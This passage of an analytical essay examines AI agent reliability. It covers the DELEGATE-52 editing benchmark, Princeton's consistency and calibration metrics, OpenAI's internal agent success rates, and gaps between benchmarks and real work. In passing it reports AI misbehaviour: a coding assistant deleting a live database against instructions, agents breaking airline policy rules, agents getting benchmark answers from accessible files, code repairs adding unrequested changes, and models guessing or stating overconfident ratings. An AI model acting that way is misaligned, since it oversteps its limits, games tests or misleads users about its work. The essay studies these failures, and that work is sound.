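OpenAI's models improved on this measure at every step, including from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, where the average score did not change. GPT-5 could improve here without a higher average score because its failures were larger. In runs with at least one critical failure, those failures lowered GPT-5's score by about 71 points and GPT-4.1's by about 63.

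Smaller errors lowered every model's score by between 3 and 8 points per run, with no clear improvement from weak models to strong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 3 points this way, GPT-4o about 4 and GPT-5.4 about 6. The comparison favors the weakest models, because their early failures left little content for smaller errors to damage. Still, nearly all of the progress on DELEGATE-52 comes from fewer large failures.

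Few documents therefore score near the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no critical failure in about 62% of its runs, and those documents usually came back close to complete. In the other 38%, critical failures lowered the score by about 50 points. A treasurer who delegates twenty edits would most likely get back a nearly correct ledger, but there is a substantial risk that about half of it would be missing or wrong. Even after several clean edits, the next one can fail suddenly. VentureBeat, a technology news site, concludes that people should review such work step by step instead of once at the end.

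Some critical failures may be less serious than their scores imply. A formatting slip that a person could fix in seconds can stop the parser from reading part of a file and sharply lower the score. Laban and colleagues made the parsers tolerate common slips, such as extra spaces and different quotation marks, but they expect a small bias to remain.

### From deleted content to altered content

Content can disappear from a document, or it can stay there and become wrong. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues counted items such as ledger entries before and after editing, in the 38 domains where such a count is meaningful:

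- deletion = 1 − min(items after / items before, 1)
- alteration = (1 − reconstruction score) − deletion

Suppose a ledger of 100 payments comes back with 90 of them and scores 70%. Of the 30 points lost, 10 come from missing payments and 20 from altered content.

Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. If these shares hold for the full set of domains, GPT-4o lost about 60 points to deletion and 25 to alteration over 20 edits, while Opus 4.6 lost about 7 to deletion and 20 to alteration. Deletion fell much more than alteration, but Opus 4.6 also had far more surviving content to alter. As a share of what survived, alterations fell from roughly three fifths to one fifth.

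A second analysis, in which Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures by type, found a smaller shift in the same direction. Deletion made up 43% of failures for GPT-4o and 28% for Opus 4.6. This method counts each failure once, however much content it removed, so it gives less weight to GPT-4o's largest deletions. The first method can miss deletions, because if a model drops one payment and invents another, the number of items stays the same and the whole loss counts as alteration.

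The shift makes errors harder to notice. A treasurer can detect ten missing payments by counting the entries, but a payment with the wrong amount leaves the count unchanged. To find it, the treasurer has to check each entry against the original, which is the work that delegation was supposed to save.

Another model is of limited help with this comparison. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely edited documents matched their originals. The rank correlation between its ratings and the parsers' scores was 0.63 across all documents, but 0.47 when the two versions were of similar length and the model couldn't use a difference in length to detect damage. Model judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked like the originals.

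Automatic tests can miss unwanted changes too. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) documents program repairs that pass their tests but add behaviour nobody requested. In the experiments with open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run, an explicit instruction to preserve the existing code made repairs more accurate and reduced unnecessary changes. Better instructions might therefore prevent some of the alterations in ordinary documents, although the study covers only code.

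### Which documents models can edit dependably

Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work in a domain if its average reconstruction score is at least 98% after 20 edits. Python programming was the only domain in which most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 domains. In more than 80% of the combinations of model and domain, the score was 80% or lower.

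The rule is strict, because a model that keeps 98% over 20 edits can lose only about 0.1% per edit. But it applies to an average over about six documents, so a model could meet it by keeping five intact and losing 12% of the sixth. Someone delegating work on one important document may need a stronger guarantee than the rule provides.

One likely reason for the lead in Python is that developers can train models most easily on tasks whose answers a program can check, and code is the main example. Outside Python, GPT-5.2 did better on documents with repetitive structure than on natural prose, though these features explain only a small part of the variation. After one pair of edits, it averaged 97% in science and engineering, 92% in structured records and 90% in everyday documents.

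The kind of edit also matters. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on edits that involve splitting and merging files or sorting content into categories, and the ledger example requires both. Scores averaged 94.0% on edits that need one type of operation and 82.6% on edits that need five. A model that reformats a ledger correctly may therefore still make mistakes when it reclassifies the expenses.

Models are much less reliable at editing images than text. In a small experiment with six photographs, Laban and colleagues asked nine image models to make changes such as giving trees autumn colours and then to reverse them. The best score after 20 edits was about 30%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 27.7% and the later 3.1 Flash Image scored 30.4%, so this test shows little sign of the gains that text models made.

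### Larger documents and irrelevant files

To study document size, Laban and colleagues took five long documents from different domains, including an accounting ledger and a calendar, and cut each one down to several shorter versions. GPT-5.4 then made the same edits to every version of a given document, with no irrelevant files in its context.

| Document size in tokens | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
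|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 89.9% |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 6,000 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 59.9% |

After two edits, scores do not decline steadily until the largest documents. After twenty, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the score by about 3.6 points. The share of content lost rises from 9% to 40% as the document grows, so GPT-5.4 becomes less accurate per line. If it made mistakes at a constant rate per line, a longer document would contain more mistakes but lose the same share of its content. The largest version is a few dozen pages at most, and many working documents are longer. The experiment covers one model, so it does not show whether newer generations handle size better than older ones.

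The tests of irrelevant files allow a comparison between model generations. Laban and colleagues removed these files, such as the organisation's expense policy for the ledger, and repeated the test with four OpenAI models.

| Model | Score after 20 edits with irrelevant files | Without them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 52.3% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 67.0% | 6.5 |
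| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 74.5% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 6.3 |

After two edits, removing the irrelevant files changed the score by less than a point for every model except GPT-5.1. After twenty edits, it made a bigger difference for the three newer models than for GPT-4.1, so these results are no evidence that OpenAI's models were getting better at ignoring irrelevant material. Users can easily leave such files out, and doing so raised GPT-5.4's score by about as much as the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

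### How artificial the test is

In May 2026 Microsoft responded to public discussion of these results. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool that was never meant to measure whether users get their work done or are satisfied with the result. The strongest models lost 19% to 34% of content over 20 edits, but less than 1% in Python. Microsoft adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight.

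That last point is plausible, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much these measures help. The basic tools that Laban and colleagues tried slightly lowered scores. The test also understates some difficulties of real work, since its documents are short, its instructions are complete, and GPT-5.4's score kept falling when runs continued to 100 edits.

Critics can also object that people rarely ask an assistant to make a complicated change and then undo it. Laban told VentureBeat that the models cannot distinguish a first step from a reversal and attempt each edit as thoroughly as they can. Merging expense files into a single ledger is also an ordinary request in its own right. The test therefore measures more than a model's ability to undo edits, but the method has other weaknesses.

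The score covers each pair as a whole, so it cannot show which of the two edits went wrong. It may also overstate how well models perform the requested edits, because a model that moves only half the payments into category files has less to put back and may still score well. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits and found that 16.7% were only partly completed. Even among pairs with almost perfect scores, the figure was 9.5%.

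Requiring the model to reverse its edits can also make scores too low. Reordering the sections of a report loses the original order, so the model often has to record that order in a separate file. A mistake in this file lowers the score after the reversal, even though a user who only wanted the new order might never need the file. Laban and colleagues do not estimate how much of the loss comes from mistakes in such records.

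The variety of edits also affects the result. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single kind of edit and its reversal ten times, it kept 87% of the content, compared with 67% for a mixture of edits on the same set of documents. An assistant given one routine job should therefore do less damage than the main scores indicate.

All 19 models faced the same edits, so these weaknesses cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking of generations. For example, GPT-5.4's score of 72% does not mean that it would ruin 28% of a typical office document.

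Testing only reversible edits also excludes common jobs such as summarising a report or rewriting it in a different style. Evidence from rewriting suggests that models damage documents when they repeat these jobs too. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examined whether models change how certain a text sounds, for example by turning a possible finding into an established one. Models rewrote scientific and clinical texts five times, each time working from their own previous version, with no reversals. The distortion grew with repeated rewriting in every condition, though its size varied between models.

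## The case that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy

Time horizons and reconstruction scores show how much work a model gets right on average. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested the reliability of 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They measured whether an agent gives the same result when someone repeats a task, rewords the request or interrupts a tool, and whether its stated confidence helps a user find its mistakes. Accuracy, the share of runs that succeed, rose by roughly 23 percentage points a year. The overall reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.09 a year on customer-service tasks and by about 0.03 a year on research questions.

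### Four questions from safety engineering

Engineers who certify aircraft or reactors do not accept a good average as proof that a system is fit for use. In the United States, flight-critical software has to run the same way every time, and regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues compared the standards of aviation, nuclear power, car making, railways and other industries, and found four concerns that recur under different names:

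- consistency: whether the system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions
- robustness: whether it keeps working when conditions change
- predictability: whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail
- safety: how serious the consequences are when it does fail

An average success rate does not determine any of the four. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time might misname a file in the other 5% of cases, or it might delete a live database, as a coding assistant from the company Replit did in 2025 despite instructions not to.

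In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not calculate this probability for agents. People can ask an agent for almost anything, so there is no fixed set of requests over which to count failures. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right outcome unsafely. Rabanser and colleagues intend the four dimensions as a working substitute until the field settles these questions.

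### How the scores work

Twelve metrics cover the four dimensions, and each runs from 0 to 1. The one closest to the concerns of someone delegating work is outcome consistency, which is how far an agent gives the same result, success or failure, when the same task is repeated. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

An agent that succeeds on half its runs scores 0 for outcome consistency, one that succeeds on 90% scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because a user can learn not to give it that task, so weak models can score high. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, answered 13% of the research questions correctly but scored 0.84 for consistency, while GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly and scored 0.60.

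The consistency dimension has three other metrics. Two compare successful runs of the same task, one by the mix of actions the agent took and the other by their order. The third measures how much cost, time and the use of other resources vary between runs.

Robustness is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, but on 60% when users phrase their requests differently, scores 0.75 for robustness to rewording. Separate ratios cover tool failures and changes in data format.

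For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100% after finishing each task. Three metrics compare the ratings with the results:

- calibration = 1 − the average gap between confidence and actual success rate, with runs grouped by confidence
- discrimination = the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure
- Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure

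Suppose an assistant edits 20 ledgers for a treasurer, reports 70% confidence in each and gets 14 right. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, the score that *Methodology*, the group's guide to the metrics, gives for random ratings. The treasurer knows that about six ledgers are wrong, but not which ones. With high discrimination, the treasurer could check the low-confidence ledgers and file the rest. The Brier score combines both properties, so it penalizes confident failures much more heavily. A failure subtracts 0.81 from the score for that run at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%.

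To calculate the safety score, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The overall score is the mean of the other three dimensions, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone.

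### Two benchmarks, repeated and disturbed

The 165 research questions come from GAIA, a benchmark that requires an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The easiest take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. Each has a short factual answer that a program can check, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly.

The customer-service tasks come from τ-bench, which the company Sierra built in June 2024. An agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database while following the airline's policy. The agent passes if the final database matches the expected one. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. According to the group's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some of the faulty answer keys required cancellations that the policy forbade.

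Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It then faced requests that GPT-4o had reworded to imitate real users, with typos and abbreviations, as well as renamed data fields and different date formats. In other runs, one in five tool calls hit a simulated fault such as a timeout, though the agent could often recover by retrying. GPT-4o also read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

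The published results differ from those in the first preprint. The group's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026), explains that the original formula for outcome consistency overestimated the variation between runs. Any task without five identical outcomes therefore scored 0. Under the corrected formula, four successes in five runs score 0.36. The group also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from an accessible file or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and it blocked access to both before the final runs.

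### Which dimensions improved

The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the dashboard's corrected scores against release date. Each score is an average over the two benchmarks, and accuracy uses the same 0-to-1 scale as the other measures.

| Measure | Approximate gain per year |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.23 |
| Calibration | 0.19 |
| Tasks with no rule violation | 0.08 |
| Discrimination | 0.04 |
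| Outcome consistency | 0.04 |
| Robustness | 0.02 |
| Overall reliability | 0.06 |

Calibration improved almost as fast as accuracy. Rule-following improved mainly on τ-bench, since even the oldest models rarely broke GAIA's rules. Claude 3 Haiku completed 36% of its airline tasks without a violation, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

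Outcome consistency and discrimination, the two measures that would help a treasurer most, improved slowly. Agents tended to take similar actions on each run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

Two OpenAI models released four months apart show the pattern. The figures come from the dashboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its τ-bench pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

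| Measure | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 33% | 63% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled while outcome consistency barely changed. Most of the seven-point rise in overall reliability came from robustness, because GPT-5.2 lost over a third of its successes when tools failed and GPT-5.5 lost none.

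The other developers made smaller gains on GAIA. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose from 53% to 76% and reliability from 0.78 to 0.82, according to the dashboard's *Provider* page for Google. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, accuracy rose from 69% to 73%, while reliability fell from 0.85 to 0.84. However, Opus 4.5 lost almost a quarter of its GAIA successes when questions were reworded, while Opus 4.7 lost only about 4%.

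Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA because τ-bench's tasks are more tightly structured. A reworded request to change a flight still leads to one of a few valid database operations. An agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may run different searches and reach different websites. If this explanation is right, reliability will improve soonest in jobs with fixed procedures, though two benchmarks are too few to establish that.

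### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Comparing the slopes directly exaggerates how much more slowly reliability improves, because accuracy had more room to rise. On GAIA, the fitted line for accuracy starts near 0.19, while the line for reliability starts at about 0.74. Reliability started higher partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the score, was already high. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench, so its successors had almost no room to improve on that measure.

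It is fairer to compare accuracy and reliability by the share of the remaining shortfall that newer models eliminated. On GAIA, the failure rate along the fitted line fell from about 81% to 31%, a cut of more than three fifths, while the reliability shortfall fell by only about a quarter. On τ-bench, the failure rate fell by almost four fifths and the reliability shortfall by about three fifths. Reliability still improved less by this measure, but its improvement on τ-bench is hard to call small.

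The overall score also combines things that users value differently. Many people who delegate a task do not mind if the agent does it differently each time, and for brainstorming they may want it to. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. That is reasonable for choosing an agent, but the headline trend still depends on the weights. About four fifths of the rise in overall reliability came from predictability, so reliability would seem to improve quickly if predictability were weighted more heavily and hardly at all if it were dropped.

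Even the gain in predictability is partly a gain in accuracy. An agent that is 90% confident about everything becomes better calibrated as its success rate approaches 90%, without learning anything about its own limits. Something like this seems to have happened on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence there in nearly every model. If overconfidence accounts for the whole calibration gap, an agent's average confidence equals its accuracy plus that gap:

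| Model on τ-bench | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21% | 67 points | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 27 points | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 11 points | 91% |

The first row comes from the *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. Stated confidence hardly changed over two years, while accuracy rose to match it. An airline that switched to harder requests might find the models overconfident again.

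The improvement on GAIA looks more genuine, because GPT-5.2 lowered its confidence when the questions were hard for it. By the same calculation, Claude 3 Haiku was about 75% confident but right only 13% of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 was at most 52% confident and right 33% of the time.

### Few tasks, short tasks and one harness

With 26 tasks, τ-bench cannot resolve small differences. If an agent goes from succeeding in three of five runs to all five on a single task, its average outcome consistency rises by 0.037, which is more than the whole gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 (0.034). The long-run trends across 15 models are better supported than any comparison between two neighbouring releases.

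Measuring outcome consistency over only a few runs also makes erratic agents look steadier than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on a task should score 0, but in five runs it will often get the same result four or five times by luck, so its average score will be 0.2.

A more serious limitation for long tasks is that the study's tasks are short. The time limit was ten minutes for GAIA and five for τ-bench, while METR's longest tasks take a skilled person more than a day and DELEGATE-52 chains 20 edits. These lengths are not directly comparable, but the Princeton study does not show how consistent an agent is after hours of work on files it has already altered. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

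From GAIA's easiest questions to its hardest, costs became less predictable for most models, but outcome consistency rose for some models and fell for others. Some of the rises came from models that failed the hard questions every time. The study therefore provides no evidence that longer chains of steps always make results more erratic, though a chain of about six steps is short compared with those in the other evidence.

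The Princeton study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and changing the harness can change a model's score substantially. On CORE-Bench, another of the group's tests, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% with the general-purpose harness that the study used for GAIA and 42% with a harness built for the benchmark, according to the results page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. In a December 2025 post collected on the group's *Insights* page, Kapoor announced that the same model had solved CORE-Bench when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. Those results measure accuracy, and a better harness might raise reliability by more, by less or not at all. Rabanser and colleagues accept that other harnesses could give quite different reliability profiles, and plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

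Where a developer allowed it, the group set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. This probably favoured the agents, and people who get better results at a higher setting may see more variation between runs than the group did.

### Whether enough accuracy makes reliability redundant

A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence in its success is always justified. Critics can therefore argue that reliability needs no separate attention, because models will eventually become reliable as their accuracy rises.

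The outcome consistency formula shows how close that point is. For an average accuracy of a, the lowest possible outcome consistency is (2a − 1)², reached when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, which is roughly the accuracy of the best models in the study. It rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The objection is therefore correct for nearly perfect agents, but an agent with 80% accuracy can still be either consistent or erratic.

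Rabanser and colleagues make a similar reply, adding that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, so accuracy on the tests in current use is likely to stay well below 100%. In their own results, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 79% accuracy over the two benchmarks, but Opus 4.7 had an outcome consistency of 0.87 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.81.

The reply is weaker for any particular job. A treasurer whose assistant has mastered the current ledgers does not move on to harder ones, and may stop caring how the remaining errors are distributed if accuracy reaches 99.9%. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this could happen in *New Paper*, their summary for general readers. They say that high-stakes unsupervised work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

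Rabanser and colleagues also concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. Extending the linear trend in their preprint would have brought agents to perfect reliability in three years. With the corrected scores, the same extrapolation gives about a year and a half for τ-bench and about six years for GAIA. The researchers reject such projections because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. The scores so far are not enough to test that expectation, because even on τ-bench unreliability has not yet fallen tenfold.

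### Whether newer models know when they are wrong

A user could tolerate an inconsistent agent that flagged its own failures, but on τ-bench most models' confidence ratings didn't help identify failures. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the answers in which a model was most confident, accuracy was no higher than if they had picked answers at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 were the exceptions, though their ratings helped only modestly.

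On GAIA, discrimination got worse in some recent models, falling from 0.80 in Opus 4.5 to 0.63 in Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was also the only consistently underconfident model, so its calibration fell from 0.97 to 0.76 even though it answered more questions correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of the 15 models, at 79%, but its discrimination was 0.57, not much better than chance. Someone who gave it 100 questions would get about 21 wrong answers, with little indication of which ones were wrong.

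The study includes no models released after May 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has tested newer models for a related ability, which is declining to answer factual questions they would otherwise get wrong. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%. A low rate is not enough, since a model could achieve it by declining questions it would have got right. Recalling facts also differs from judging whether a completed job is correct. But such a wide gap between models released in the same season suggests that developers' training choices affect guessing at least as much as general progress does, so users cannot assume that the newest or most capable model is the least likely to guess.

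## The case that gains are smaller in real work

Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and an agreed way to grade the result, but work inside a company often has neither. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its own research staff gave to agents, and Google released comparable figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used these figures to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person roughly 9 to 16 minutes. Benchmark trends imply that agents can do tasks tens of times longer at the same success rate, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

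### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers the coding agents that its research organisation uses every day. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths, but agents still needed a lot of steering on long tasks. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The success rate without help was therefore less than half the overall rate for tasks of that length.

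In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is about supervised work, so agents could still fail often without human help.

On 18 November, OpenAI (2026) published a second *Research acceleration* post, which gave success rates without human intervention. The table uses the figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

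| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in points | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 25% |

Unassisted success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. But at both lengths, agents still failed more often than they succeeded in October.

The kind of work mattered even more than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes this coding as complex. Programmers can test such code by running it, so the success rate is not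 low simply because the work is hard to check.

### How OpenAI identified successes

OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines the record of a task and judges how it turned out, instead of asking its researchers to mark each task. The September analysis excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier marked as uncertain. OpenAI also left out of its chart any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The time a person would need for each task is also an estimate, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks.

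Excluding uncertain outcomes could bias the success rate in either direction. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 45 clearly fail and 15 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 47% (40 of 85), but the true rate could be from 40% to 55%. The published rate is too high if agents are worst at work whose results are hard to judge. It may be too low if satisfied researchers tend to close a session without commenting on the result, since many of the uncertain tasks may then be successes.

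The November comparison of March and October used an updated method, so its figures do not continue the September series. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The success rates therefore cover a broad range of technical work, and high-level planning was only a small part of what agents did.

### Why the choice of tasks matters

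A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. OpenAI warns that these changes may have affected the trend. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

A change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall success rate even if no agent improves. Suppose a team gives agents only monitoring and inference code tasks, and success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the combined success rate rises from 36% to 47%. OpenAI did record notable growth in monitoring between January and August. How much this raised the published rates depends on how many monitoring tasks would take a person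 two hours or more.

Other choices about what to delegate lower the success rate. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated higher-level and longer work over time. Sorting tasks by length keeps the longer ones from lowering the rate for short ones, but it doesn't account for tasks of the same length becoming vaguer or less familiar. A researcher who gave an agent a routine three-hour repair in March might try an unfamiliar three-hour experiment in October. Agents could then have improved more than the published rates show.

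The October figure of 46% for unassisted success on two-to-four-hour tasks covers only the tasks that researchers gave to an agent. Researchers presumably keep back some tasks that they expect an agent to fail, so the rate across all their work of that length would be lower.

OpenAI could separate improvements in its models from changes in what researchers choose to ask for by saving a sample of past requests and giving it to each new model. That would turn real work into a benchmark, but the sample would gradually stop resembling what researchers currently need.

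### Naam's comparison with benchmark trends

Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, while real work is messier. To measure the difference, Naam compared 80% horizons inside Google and OpenAI with horizons derived from benchmarks. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The Google figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document that describes the model and its test results.

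METR has not measured a time horizon for every model, so Naam used estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Such a conversion fits a line between the index and the logarithm of the METR horizon for models that have both, then uses the line to estimate horizons for other models. Because the line predicts the logarithm of the horizon, an error of a few points in the index multiplies or divides the estimated horizon.

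Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons with two benchmark estimates. The estimate for the same model that each company used is 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. The estimate for the best models available on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's.

Dividing 26.7 hours by 177 gives nine minutes, so the division is correct for Google. For OpenAI, dividing by 133 gives 12 minutes, and using the adjusted 16 minutes would lower the ratio to 100. OpenAI's October success rates lead to a similar horizon. METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes if each of the two length bands is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

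The benchmark side of the comparison is less certain. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of 27 hours, whereas Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, a much harder standard. METR's earlier 80% horizons were 4 to 14 times shorter than its 50% horizons. If that range still holds, METR's 27-hour result from November corresponds to an 80% horizon of two to seven hours, which is 7 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 to 16 minutes. The ratio of 33 is at the top of this plausible range, and the ratio of 133 is far outside it.

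An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would also imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours. METR's earlier tasks took people 30 hours at most, so they can't test the trend line at that length. Naam's larger ratios are a fair criticism of extending benchmark trends that far, but they exaggerate the gap between real work and what METR has measured.

The gap is also larger because it is measured at an 80% success rate. At 50%, METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures.

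Naam makes a similar comparison with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. The horizons it projects are more than 100 times those inside OpenAI and Google, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. METR's trend is too slow to produce a tripling by October. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 2.2-fold in four months, so even if OpenAI's horizon had not grown at all, the gap between it and METR's trend would have little more than doubled. For the gap with *AI 2027* to triple, either the scenario's forecast must be steeper than METR's measurements or real-work horizons must have fallen.

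### Three replies to Naam

One of the three objections Naam records from critics is that ECI may not be the right measure. Replacing it with METR's own measurements, as above, removes much of the 133-fold gap but still leaves horizons several times longer than those in real work. The objection weakens Naam's largest numbers but doesn't overturn the general conclusion.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because each compares a company's models with benchmark estimates for the same models. It could help explain why the ratios are much larger when they use the best models from any developer for comparison.

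Some evidence does suggest that agents have taken on a large share of the work at Anthropic. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% figure measures how much work Claude takes on, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of unassisted success.

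METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, found that the company's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam criticises Anthropic for those redactions and for publishing less about its internal work than OpenAI does. Without success rates by task length, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its agents can reliably complete longer tasks in real work.

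The third reply is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong, or to find a bug that doesn't exist. METR's tasks contain few such cases, because people completed most of them while being timed.

Impossible tasks shorten an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. If slightly more than one in five tasks at every length is impossible, an agent that completes all the others still succeeds on less than 80%, so it has no 80% horizon. The table shows the October horizons recalculated after removing different shares of impossible tasks.

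| Share of tasks assumed impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 3 h 1 min | 26 min |
| 20% | 4 h 8 min | 44 min |

With a 20% share, the correction would nearly triple the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents. That horizon would still be much shorter than METR's results imply, because the uncorrected gap is 33-fold.

### Whose hours the horizons count

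A difference in how task length is measured may explain more of the gap than any of the three replies. METR measures tasks by how long they take someone new to the project. OpenAI's figures use estimates of how long a human would need, and people on a research team would naturally imagine a colleague who already knows the code.

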